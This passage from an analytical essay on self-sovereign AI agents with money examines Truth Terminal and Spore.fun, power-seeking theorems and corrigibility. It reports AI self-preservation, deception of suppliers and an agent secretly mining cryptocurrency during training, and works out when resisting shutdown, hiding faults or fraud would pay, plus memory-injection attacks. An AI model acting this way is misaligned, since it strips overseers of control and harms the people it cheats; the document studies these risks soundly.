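Savings weaken the sponsor's power to stop the agent well before that point. A sponsor who pays $168 every week can stop the agent within about a week, but one who hands over $50,000 at the start may have to wait 298 weeks. Anyone who wants to keep this control should pay in small instalments, and should count the agent's own income when estimating how long it would keep running after payments stop.

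Customers partly replace the sponsor. If an agent earns $200 a week and spends $168, losing any customer who pays more than $32 a week makes it run at a loss. A single big customer is therefore close to being a sponsor, unlike any one of thousands of small customers.

Suppliers can still refuse the agent's money, and this can stop the agent even if only some of them refuse. Suppose the cheapest host turns the agent away and moving to the next one raises the agent's total costs by 25%, to $210 a week. If it earns $200 a week, it can no longer cover its costs. The closer competition has pushed the agent's income to its costs, the smaller the increase needed to cause a shortfall. But an agent with a large gift in the bank can pay the higher costs without earning more.

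But a sponsor saves money by cutting an agent off, while a supplier loses a paying customer. One agent's $168 a week is hardly worth a legal risk, and a careful host might well refuse it. Ten thousand such agents, however, would bring in about $87 million a year for whoever supplied them.

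## Applying the checks to agents that have run

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, became famous in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. That December, the Spore.fun project released agents that issued their own tokens and could produce offspring. Researchers cite both as early self-sovereign agents, but they were set up very differently. One man chose Truth Terminal's posts and managed its wallet, whereas Spore.fun's builders put their agents' keys in enclaves. An evaluator can ask the same questions about each: who could sign transactions, who could halt or edit the agent, where the money came from, and what became of it.

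### Who wrote Truth Terminal's posts

The newsletter brainwormsusa describes Truth Terminal as the experimental art project of Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer. He fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project. The bot began posting on X in June 2024.

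Ayrey told Agnew that, for the posts, the model wrote possible continuations of a text, he selected one, and the model carried on from there until he arrived at something novel. The model wrote the words, but selecting the continuations gave Ayrey a lot of influence over them. If he picked from four continuations at each of five steps, for example, he was choosing one of 4⁵, or 1,024, possible texts.

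International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey also filtered the bot's responses before posting, to catch prejudiced remarks and information that might do harm, though he called the tweets "its own". The bot could have written every tweet while Ayrey's choices still shaped what the account published. To judge Truth Terminal's intelligence autonomy, an evaluator would need to see the branches Ayrey rejected.

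The influence went both ways, since Ayrey also told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, by being funny, to take actions on its behalf. He wasn't sure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot on X. A program that can talk its operator into things has some power over him, but Ayrey could stop listening, and he filtered the bot's posts.

### A gift, a coin and a wallet

Truth Terminal got its first large sum by asking for it. In an exchange on X, it told the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about its plans, which included a token sold only to people who had engaged with it enough. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a wallet address and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the transfer to 9 July 2024.

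The bot didn't issue the token that made it famous. Someone else created GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus, three months later on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a meme coin on the Solana blockchain. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the total value of the coins passed $225 million within days. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit an anonymous developer with creating the coin, and Protos reports Ayrey's statement that neither he nor the bot did.

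Even so, the story that an AI had launched its own coin spread widely and reached the academic literature. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that Truth Terminal issued GOAT, while *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) credits its fans. The difference matters when accounting for the agent's funds, because an agent that issues and sells a token has raised money by its own action, while one that receives tokens from strangers has received gifts.

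Truth Terminal's wealth was mostly gifts. The Daily Dot reported a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, funded by meme-coin traders. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, put the bot's holdings at over $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT, when the coin's total value was above $400 million. Agnew puts the figure at over a million dollars. These figures probably differ mainly because the price kept changing. "Millionaire" therefore described what the tokens would have fetched on a particular day if the bot could have sold them all at the market price.

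It seems fair to count the gifts as earnings, since the audience on X was paying for entertainment, much as people tip a busker. But these reports don't compare the bot's income with its bills, so they don't establish that it covered its costs. Many of the donors were also traders who stood to gain if the bot promoted their coin.

Custody is much clearer, because Ayrey described it himself in a post quoted by IQ.wiki: "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me". He could therefore sign transactions regardless of the bot's output. Protos reports that he also modified the code and could terminate the bot at any moment, so one person could take the money, change the agent and stop it. Protos interprets the exchange with Andreessen to mean that Andreessen knew he was really donating to Ayrey, but Andreessen's own firm described the bot as an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently.

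### From a founder to a foundation

In the same post, Ayrey promised to transfer the wallet to a legal entity. Hu and colleagues report that he considered a charitable trust, which would hold the assets while a board of trustees guided the AI's development. He compared the bot to a badly behaved teenage boy, and the trustees would teach it that it lived in a society.

He announced a foundation in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the foundation would manage the wallets and intellectual property and protect the project from outside interference. Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (2025) adds that it could hire a team and buy graphics processors. If it did buy them, the foundation would own the hardware and could halt the bot itself.

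The foundation may have reduced Ayrey's power. How far it did so depends on who controls it, how many people have to approve a payment, and whether he can replace them. The first reported transaction does not settle these questions. ChainCatcher mentions a financial committee that discussed the wallet with Ayrey, while *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, by Jakobson, names the founder in its headline as the seller of the bot's Fartcoin, another meme coin. In both accounts, people decided to sell. The sale was private, and Ayrey said it was on condition that the buyers held the tokens responsibly.

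Pandey quotes Ayrey's goal for 2025 as making the bot a "sovereign, independent entity", and ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term arrangement on the way there. Ayrey didn't claim that the bot was already independent, and the stronger claims came mostly from other people.

### How Spore.fun was meant to work

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala, the enclave cloud, built Spore.fun to remove the human operator. They launched it on 25 December 2024 with the rule that only AI may create AI. Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside one of Phala's enclaves, and Hu and Rong describe a life cycle with four steps:

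1. The agent issues a meme coin on Pump.fun and promotes it on X.
2. It pays Phala for computing from its own treasury.
3. If the coin reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent creates offspring. They inherit a file of settings, such as how often to post, with random changes.
4. If the coin doesn't reach that valuation in time, for example within 14 days, the agent shuts down.

The valuation in the third step is the "fully diluted" one:

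valuation = price of one token × number of tokens that will ever exist

A coin with a billion tokens meets the threshold at a price of a twentieth of a cent per token. The agent may own only a few of those tokens, and selling them would push the price down, so the threshold measures the coin's popularity and is a poor guide to how much money the agent has.

People also had more say than the founding rule suggests. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of the parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. It also gives the threshold as "currently" $500,000, which implies that someone could change it.

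### What became of the agents

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of them replies, and traced the agents' tokens and transactions on Solana. They also interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Their field study didn't include trying to extract a key or halt an agent, so its evidence on control comes from the design and the people who built it.

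The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. Six more agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Adam and Eve averaged three children each, the third generation 0.67 and the fourth 0.25. On 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants were dead, but the original agent was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.

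Automated traders called snipers caused much of the early trouble. They watched the public wallets that paid for each new coin and bought the first, cheapest tokens in the same block as the launch. That left little for ordinary buyers and drained the new agent's market. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out the first generation, but the original agent survived, so they presumably mean the first attempts to launch offspring.

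The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one the snipers had hit least. Ordinary buyers complained because they had also bought into launches the agent then dropped. A second patch had the agent launch candidates at random, drop any with suspicious buying, and publish the coin's address only once the buying looked natural.

Reproduction later slowed as the craze for meme coins cooled. The agents all earned their income from one kind of buyer, so a change in the market affected every agent at once. Copies that share a supplier have much the same problem.

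The original agent's survival is also poor evidence that its income covered its costs. At the $168 a week used in the earlier budget, its $114,072 balance would last about 679 weeks, or 13 years, with no further income. That assumes the agent could convert the whole balance into spendable money. Some of the balance may have come from dead offspring, because *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* reports that their remaining assets went back to the parent. Hu and Rong instead describe a communal treasury. They don't report what the agent paid Phala.

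Similar claims about other agents have the same gap. Both studies describe an experiment called *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* as the first complete run of ElizaOS inside an enclave and as a demonstration of economic self-sustainability, but neither gives its income or costs. One study attributes the experiment to Nous Research, an AI group, and the other to Flashbots, a blockchain research company.

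### Who could stop or change a Spore.fun agent

Accounts of Spore.fun conflict on whether its developers could stop the agents. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that once agents of this kind are running, not even the deployer can control or terminate them alone. Their field study, however, reports that the developers could terminate any agent at will with a kill switch.

The field study is more convincing because it drew on interviews with the developers, and a developer quoted in *Trustless Autonomy* supports it. This developer said the team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun that would make the enclave server stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. This automatic rule is narrower than a power to stop any agent at any time. But Phala's team had built the project and Phala's servers ran it, so the developer and the host were effectively the same party. Phala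 still advertises Spore.fun as agents that evolve "without human intervention".

The patches are evidence that the developers could change the agents as well. A parent agent launched its children's coins, so changing the launch procedure changed what the parent did. Hu and Rong consider these interventions crucial to the later generations' survival and wonder whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild.

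The key to the money was supposed to stay in the enclave, and the same developer said his team's agent ran entirely inside one, with no developer access even to its email or X account. He also said that he needed "ultimate control over everything running inside the agent". Under his company's key-management system, updates could be approved with a single key, by several signers or by a vote. Whether anyone could have used an update to take a Spore.fun agent's money depends on which of these the agent used.

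X could limit an agent's posts or suspend its account. It allows 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number for accounts that post through its developer interface, and adopted a policy against inauthentic accounts in April 2025. The original agent averaged about 143 posts a day, so the daily limit was not much of an obstacle. A suspension would have been much worse because the agent advertised its coin on X, but Hu and Rong don't report one.

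Strangers could also influence the agents through memory injection, because each agent stored the mentions and replies it received on X and drew on them later. Trolls got one agent to repeat an insult by sending it the insult many times. The developer in *Trustless Autonomy* described people filling an agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned that token.

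### Did Adam and Eve choose?

Hu and Rong also report a possible sign of self-government. Adam and Eve had identical code and had been running separately for only about two weeks when a developer proposed adding "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its children, but Eve welcomed the proposal.

The agents had expressed preferences, but a person decided what followed from them, which weakens the case for calling this a choice. Tong wrote a memo that turned the two posts into separate rules. Adam's line would launch coins quickly with no protection from snipers. Eve's would accept proposals from people, cap what each could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of the treasury.

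Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the two agents' memories and to the randomness in a language model's output, not to any conscious decision. They add that the path to this difference cannot be reproduced reliably. To help separate the two causes, researchers could run many copies of each agent with its own memory and many with the other agent's memory, and put the same proposal to all of them. If the answers switched along with the memories, the memories would explain the difference, but if copies with the same memory often disagreed, randomness would explain much of it.

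Even a stable preference would not pass the test for self-government. Adam objected to one feature of its offspring but didn't question the goal the developers had set, which was to promote a coin and reproduce.

### Why people build such agents

*Trustless Autonomy* is the fullest account of the builders' reasons. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people for 60 to 90 minutes each, mostly developers and founders at companies that provide decentralised computing, finance or games, along with a few researchers. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS. Many interviewees were recruited through other interviewees' contacts, and most had a professional stake in the technology, so the study is better evidence of what builders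 think than of how their agents perform.

Their main reason was trust. People who buy a meme coin worry that its founder will "dump" it by selling a large holding and leaving everyone else with worthless tokens. One developer said investors feel safer when agents hold the private keys, because no human can then dump the coins. Others distrusted any system in which one company can change the rules. Agents were also convenient, because they can keep applying a group's spending policy after its members have left and can sign transactions at night without anyone having to get up.

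The fear of dumping is a good reason to seal an agent's key, but not to make the agent unstoppable, since a developer who can halt an agent but can't sign for it can't take the money. Builders often present the two measures together. A sealed key also protects investors only from humans, not from the agent itself. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September vending-machine test deceived suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with one interviewee's claim that AIs won't trick people the way humans do.

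The builders were frank about the drawbacks. Hu and colleagues describe the central dilemma as putting an unreliable model where nobody can correct it. Adding a kill switch restores human control but brings back the trusted party the design was supposed to remove. One developer pointed out that it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has been shut down for good. Another said that agents on his app publish material that breaks the community's norms, and nobody can delete it.

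The interviewees also suggested partial answers, such as human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group of signers who could freeze an agent or approve its upgrades. An agent that a single counselor could block would not have negative sovereignty.

Several builders doubted that existing agents are as independent as the label implies. One observed that the models and the logic connecting them don't run on a blockchain, and that the agents interact with people on centralised platforms. Another said most agents today would stop working if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. A third, discussing a coin that someone else had launched, said his team still controlled whether the agent kept running.

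These remarks are hard to reconcile with the study's own summary, which says decentralised agents have a low risk from any single point of failure and no kill switch by default. The summary seems to describe the intended design, so the interviews are probably a better guide to the agents people had deployed by 2025.

### The answers side by side

The table compares both projects on the same questions. The levels come from *Self-Sovereign Agent* and run from an ordinary tool at Level 1 to full self-sovereignty at Level 4.

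| Check | Truth Terminal | Original Spore.fun agent | Its thirteen descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could spend the money | Ayrey, then a foundation from January 2025 | The sealed program, and possibly whoever could approve an update | As for the original |
| Who could halt it | Ayrey | The developers, through Phala's servers | The developers, and an automatic rule if the coin did badly |
| Who could change it | Ayrey | The developers, by patching it. Strangers, by planting text in its memory | As for the original, and token holders could vote on traits before launch |
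| Source of money | Gifts from Andreessen and traders | Demand for its own coin | Demand for their own coins |
| Evidence that it covered its costs | None | A large balance, but no published bills | None |
| Last reported state | Managed by a foundation, January 2025 | Running, 18 May 2025 | All dead by 18 May 2025 |
| Level | 1 | 2 at most | 2 at most |

Spore.fun's agents reproduced, but they don't meet Level 3, which requires agents to set up copies on other hosts. Child agents ran in Phala's enclaves, as their parents did, so Phala could have stopped all of them by switching off its servers.

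Automation is the best-supported claim, since Spore.fun's agents issued coins, posted and launched offspring without a person approving each step. It is plausible that nobody else could sign for them, but that depends on the rules for updates. Neither project supports a claim that nobody could stop the agent.

The weaknesses were mostly visible in what the founders and developers said and did in public. Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet, and later described sovereignty as a goal for the coming year. Spore.fun's developers repaired the launch procedure after the launch, which they could not have done if the program were beyond their control. So an evaluator who hears that an agent is independent should ask who fixed its last serious bug, and how. If the agent posts on X through the developer interface, the evaluator could also ask whose phone number is on the account.

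## Judging whether holding money gives an agent reason to resist control

No account of Truth Terminal or Spore.fun describes an agent that tried to stop its developers from patching it or switching it off. Those agents may have lacked the ability to resist, or they may have had no reason to. Which explanation is right matters for later agents, because one with both the ability and a reason could spend its money on escaping the overrides that an audit found.

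Two arguments, instrumental convergence and selection, suggest that a capable agent could have a reason to resist control. The first concerns what helps an agent reach its goal, and the second concerns which agents keep running over time. Neither requires the agent to be conscious or to want freedom. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that an agent may find it rational to keep its money, computing power and copies simply because losing them would interfere with its objective.

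### Why most goals favour staying switched on

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Common examples are money, computing power and continued operation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which explains why an agent with almost any goal would have reason to keep operating.

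The argument holds only if the agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, so that a shutdown now would set that goal back. The agent must also be able to foresee that loss and act on what it foresees. And it must not care about anything else, such as obeying its owner, enough to outweigh the loss.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this argument into mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them. An optimal agent follows the plan that collects the most reward. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the different reward functions it might have:

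Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

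If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorems concern how often each option is optimal when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. Four different rewards can go to four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. With a hundred such states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for environments where shutdown is a dead end and other choices leave more outcomes open.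 In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal not to die immediately, even when the rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

The theorems don't model money, but it plausibly works like extra states, since an agent with $300 can do things that an agent with no money can't.

The power-seeking theorems are narrower than the conclusion people often draw from them. They cover optimal agents in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites later extensions to some less-than-optimal agents and to agents that learn their own goals. The further claim that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Moving towards more power isn't always optimal, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*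 (2022) describes an environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it by any means. Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't make this distinction. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

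Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He objects that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, which is a different matter. But shutdown is the relevant concern for someone who wants to switch off a subtitle agent. Ignoring an order to stop also takes much less ruthlessness than robbing a bank, so the bank robbery example is less reassuring about shutdown than about the disempowerment of humanity.

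His objections to the counting are harder to answer. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour going there. If the theorems predict behaviour, a designer could contain agents by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is shutdown under another name, we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states. Training also doesn't pick a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one and that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others.

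Another objection is that a trained system need not maximise anything over the long term. A language model that answers questions may have no goal that outlasts the conversation. Turner has since written, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that there is no good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk unless someone prompts them towards a large-scale task. But he worries about people building agents around these models and telling them to complete large projects. One reason to expect such systems, which Grace (2022) lists in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that goal-directed behaviour is likely to be economically valuable.

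So the objection is stronger for a chatbot than for an agent whose developer has told it to keep earning and stay online. That agent has a long-term goal by design, but the instruction doesn't make it a maximiser. It may pursue the goal with little effort, lose track of it, or put its owner's orders first.

An agent's reason to resist control also depends on how much power it could gain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A program with a few hundred dollars has no such chance, and it depends on hosts and customers who can refuse to deal with it.

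### What a shutdown order costs the agent

Corrigibility is an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown. It differs from override, which works without the agent's cooperation. An owner who controls the only server an agent runs on can shut it down even if it isn't corrigible, so corrigibility matters most when nobody can override the agent.

People need to be able to correct an agent because no one can write instructions for every situation in advance. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that treats alignment as an incomplete contract, in which the principal's continued oversight fills the gaps. The typical goals in *Self-Sovereign Agent* make correction difficult. Shutdown is failure by definition for an agent whose goal is to survive, and it ends all future income for one whose goal is revenue. Changing the revenue goal would probably end that income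 too.

Suppose an agent has a surplus of $32 a week and its objective is the total surplus over the next year, or $1,664. Its owner orders it to stop. It could instead move to another host for $300, with a 60% chance of success. If the move fails, the agent stops and has spent the $300 for nothing. The expected value of resisting is

0.6 × $1,664 − $300 ≈ $698

and the value of complying is zero. In general, resisting pays if

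p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V the future income at stake and c the cost of trying. Here any chance above about 18% is enough. If the agent looked only eight weeks ahead, V would be $256, and even a certain escape wouldn't be worth $300. The same is true for an agent whose competitors have pushed its surplus down to $2 a week. An agent told to survive doesn't get this brake, because money is of no use to it after a shutdown and it may as well spend everything it has on escaping.

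An agent's reason to resist control comes from its objective, and money mostly provides the means. An agent with the same objective but only $100 couldn't pay for the move. Money adds to the reason only if the agent stands to lose something by giving it up. For example, an agent told to build up its balance would have more reason to resist shutdown if the owner would then empty its wallet.

Changing the objective can remove the incentive without changing anything else about the agent.

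| What the objective counts | Complying | Resisting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's surplus, whatever the owner says | $0 | $698 | The agent does better by resisting |
| Only surplus earned before a stop order | $0 | −$300 | The agent may gain by preventing the order |
| A year's surplus, with a credit of $1,664 for stopping when told | $1,664 | $698 | A larger credit would reward provoking an order |

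An agent can prevent an order to stop simply by hiding a fault that would make the owner send one. If hiding the fault gives the agent a 50% chance of another year, doing so is worth $832 under the objective in the second row. The credit in the third row removes this motive because it makes stopping worth as much as carrying on. Thorstad gives a more extreme case, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Nobody would pay for its work, because it would switch itself off at the first opportunity, but it shows that intelligent agents don't necessarily resist shutdown.

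The harder step is getting a trained model to have the objective someone wrote down. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained to pay its bills might similarly learn to value holding money. Thorstad doubts that capable language models would make such a crude mistake, and reports that GPT-4o readily explained why hoarding keys would be wrong. That explanation shows that GPT-4o understood the goal, but it doesn't show what the model would do after weeks of running a business. Punishing the behaviour may not fix it. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, power-seeking often leads to results that earn rewards, so negative feedback could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

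### Which agents are left after two years

The selection argument would hold even if no agent wanted anything or reasoned about shutdown, and nobody intended the result. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, of which 900 always stop when told and 100 have a quirk that makes half of the stop orders fail. Each month, owners and hosts order 5% of the agents to stop. After two years, about 263 of the obedient agents and 54 of the others remain, so the share of agents with the quirk has risen from 10% to 17%.

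The number of agents with the quirk still fell from 100 to 54. Selection can build up a trait over time only if agents vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect which agents survive. These three conditions are met today to different degrees.

Agents vary because developers write different instructions and choose different models, and each agent's memory grows from its own dealings. Their survival also differs, because an agent that can't pay its bills stops running. But a sponsor can keep an agent that earns too little running for years, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that bankruptcy on a blockchain is reversible. Anyone can revive the agent decades later by topping up its wallet, provided its code and somewhere to run it still exist.

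Inheritance is the weakest of the three. An agent that copied itself to a new machine would pass on its traits very faithfully, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* presents this as something existing tools could support, not as common practice. Spore.fun's agents produced only thirteen offspring. For now, developers do most of the copying by reusing the designs of agents they see making money. That may be enough for selection to work slowly, even if no agent copies itself.

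*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how an agent could drift from its owner's original objective after the owner dies or loses the keys. Nobody notices or corrects the drift, and markets keep rewarding whatever is profitable, until the objective no longer describes what the agent does. The paper compares such agents to feral cats, which kill billions of birds in the United States each year even though nothing is wrong with the cats. The paper is speculative design, so it shows how this could happen, not that it has.

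Selection needn't favour resistance, though. While owners supply the money and fix the faults, an agent that accepts repairs may well outlast one that doesn't, as Spore.fun's patches suggest. Customers may also prefer an agent that somebody can correct. Selection starts to favour evasion when the people giving stop orders no longer keep the agent running.

### The training run that mined cryptocurrency

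The most direct evidence of an agent taking resources without being asked comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba. Reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it wide attention in March 2026. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a language model for programming and similar tasks. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

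During training, an AI agent diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside computer. No prompt asked for either, and its tasks didn't require them. The researchers found out after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside break-in. When the violations recurred across several runs, they checked the training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

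*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the report with long-standing warnings about instrumental goals. The evidence for that interpretation is thin. The team came across the behaviour by accident, so there was no comparison group, and its account omits the number of episodes, the amount mined and who would have received the coins. The team also didn't test why the agent did it. Mining took computing power away from training, and an agent rewarded for finishing programming tasks had no obvious use for the proceeds. The model may have repeated a pattern from its training data while trying things out.

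The instrumental explanation would be much stronger if we knew that mining became more common as training went on, that the episodes that included it earned higher rewards, and that the agent could have spent the coins. The report is good evidence that an agent can take resources nobody offered it, but weak evidence that this agent did so for the sake of a goal.

Other evidence is mixed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Axios mentions an agent that decided unprompted to look for a job, and Anthropic's 2025 finding that its Claude 4 Opus model could hide its intentions and act to keep itself running. But Ball notes that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in took none of the steps that would be rational for an agent trying to survive a shutdown.

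### Whether crime would pay

Honest work may leave an agent little surplus, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal or semi-legal work pays much better. Ordinary malware usually stays as its author wrote it, but an agent could refine a fraud based on what worked. An agent launched for harmless purposes might therefore drift into crime gradually. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to commit or assist crimes, because competition would leave little profit in legal jobs. One of his examples is searching public data for embarrassing secrets about individuals.

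Suppose an agent's honest business brings in a surplus of $32 a week and has a 1% weekly chance of ending. The business lasts 100 weeks on average and earns $3,200. Fraud brings in $500 a week, but with a 5% weekly chance that somebody shuts the agent down. The agent then lasts 20 weeks on average and earns $10,000. An agent that cared only about revenue would choose fraud unless the weekly risk of shutdown exceeded about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the appeal of fraud depends on enforcement as well as on the agent. Ball is very uncertain how much crime to expect, since laws and institutions affect the incentives.

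The reply is that alignment training can keep an agent from committing fraud even when fraud is profitable. *Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits narrows what the agent will do, but doesn't treat this as a complete safeguard. *Let It Flow* describes one attempt at such training. After the mining incident, the team built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that was easier to finish by altering protected system files, and paired them with examples of an agent doing the work safely.

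Even a small failure rate matters when an agent runs for a long time. If a model refuses 99.9% of its chances to break the law, and each chance is independent, an agent that meets a thousand of them has a 63% chance of giving in at least once. A single lapse doesn't mean the agent will keep breaking the law, and the same training may lead it to stop afterwards. The lies to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine test suggest that smaller acts of dishonesty are the more immediate problem.

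The reply seems fairly strong against serious crime if the agent runs on a carefully trained model. It is much weaker for agents in general, because the people who release them choose the models. Ball points out that nobody can impose alignment on every AI company, and says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. If illegal work pays, the agents most willing to do it will have the most money for new copies.

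## Deciding whether something that is not a person can own

An agent that earns $500 a week from fraud can spend the money, even though it should go back to the people the agent cheated. Honest earnings raise a similar problem. A thief who copied the subtitle agent's key could spend the $600 the agent earned as easily as the agent can, but hardly anyone would say the thief owns the money. If the agent owns it, that must be because of something other than having the key.

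People can also own things they can't control. Someone who loses the password to a wallet still owns the coins in it, and a two-year-old can inherit a house. The legal scholar Tony Honoré is known internationally for his work on ownership (Hodgson, 2012, *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). He remarked that people who used "mine" only for what they had in hand would live in a different world from ours.

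People can still be treated as the owners of stolen cryptocurrency after they lose the ability to sign for it. A thief usually wants to exchange the coins for something, and an exchange may refuse coins that it traces to a theft, which treats them as somebody else's. Some cryptocurrency enthusiasts nevertheless think that whoever controls coins owns them, because transfers are final.

### What a key gives and what it leaves out

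The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in the 1910s that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations between two parties:

- A claim means that the other party has a duty to the holder. If the agent has a claim to its $600, other people have a duty not to take it.
- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, means that the holder has no duty to the other party to refrain. An agent at liberty to spend its money on a server wrongs nobody by doing so.
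- A power means that the holder can change the other party's rights and duties. A seller uses one to make a buyer the new owner.
- An immunity means that the other party lacks such a power over the holder. A stranger can't sign away someone else's house.

*'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* combines Hohfeld's analysis with Honoré's. It argues that the "bundle of rights" in ownership contains all four of Hohfeld's entitlements (claims, privileges, powers and immunities), each matched by a legal position that someone else holds.

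A key gives its holder the ability to move coins, which is different from having rights over them. A thief with the key can move the coins but has no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to make a buyer their rightful owner. An enclave stops other people from signing for the coins, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to leave them alone. A liberty to spend the coins means little by itself, because it is only the absence of a duty to leave them unspent. An agent that can't have duties has that liberty trivially, as does a rock.

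Honoré listed eleven standard incidents of ownership, meaning the rights and burdens that a full owner normally has. The table applies them to an agent whose key no one else can use.

| Incident | What the key provides in fact | What other people would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive control, if the enclave holds | A duty to keep out, and help in recovering stolen coins |
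| Right to use | Holding and spending the coins | Acceptance that nobody else has a better claim |
| Right to manage | Deciding who may borrow the coins, and on what terms | Treating the agent's agreements as binding |
| Right to the income | Receiving interest and fees at its address | A duty to pay what they owe |
| Right to the capital | Giving away, using up or destroying the coins | Accepting the recipient as the new owner |
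| Right to security | Nobody else can sign | An immunity from confiscation |
| Transmissibility | Sending the coins to a successor, if the program names one | Recognising the successor |
| Absence of term | A key that doesn't expire | Respecting the ownership while the agent is switched off |
| Duty to prevent harm | At most, a program that avoids harmful uses | Treating the agent as bound by the duty |
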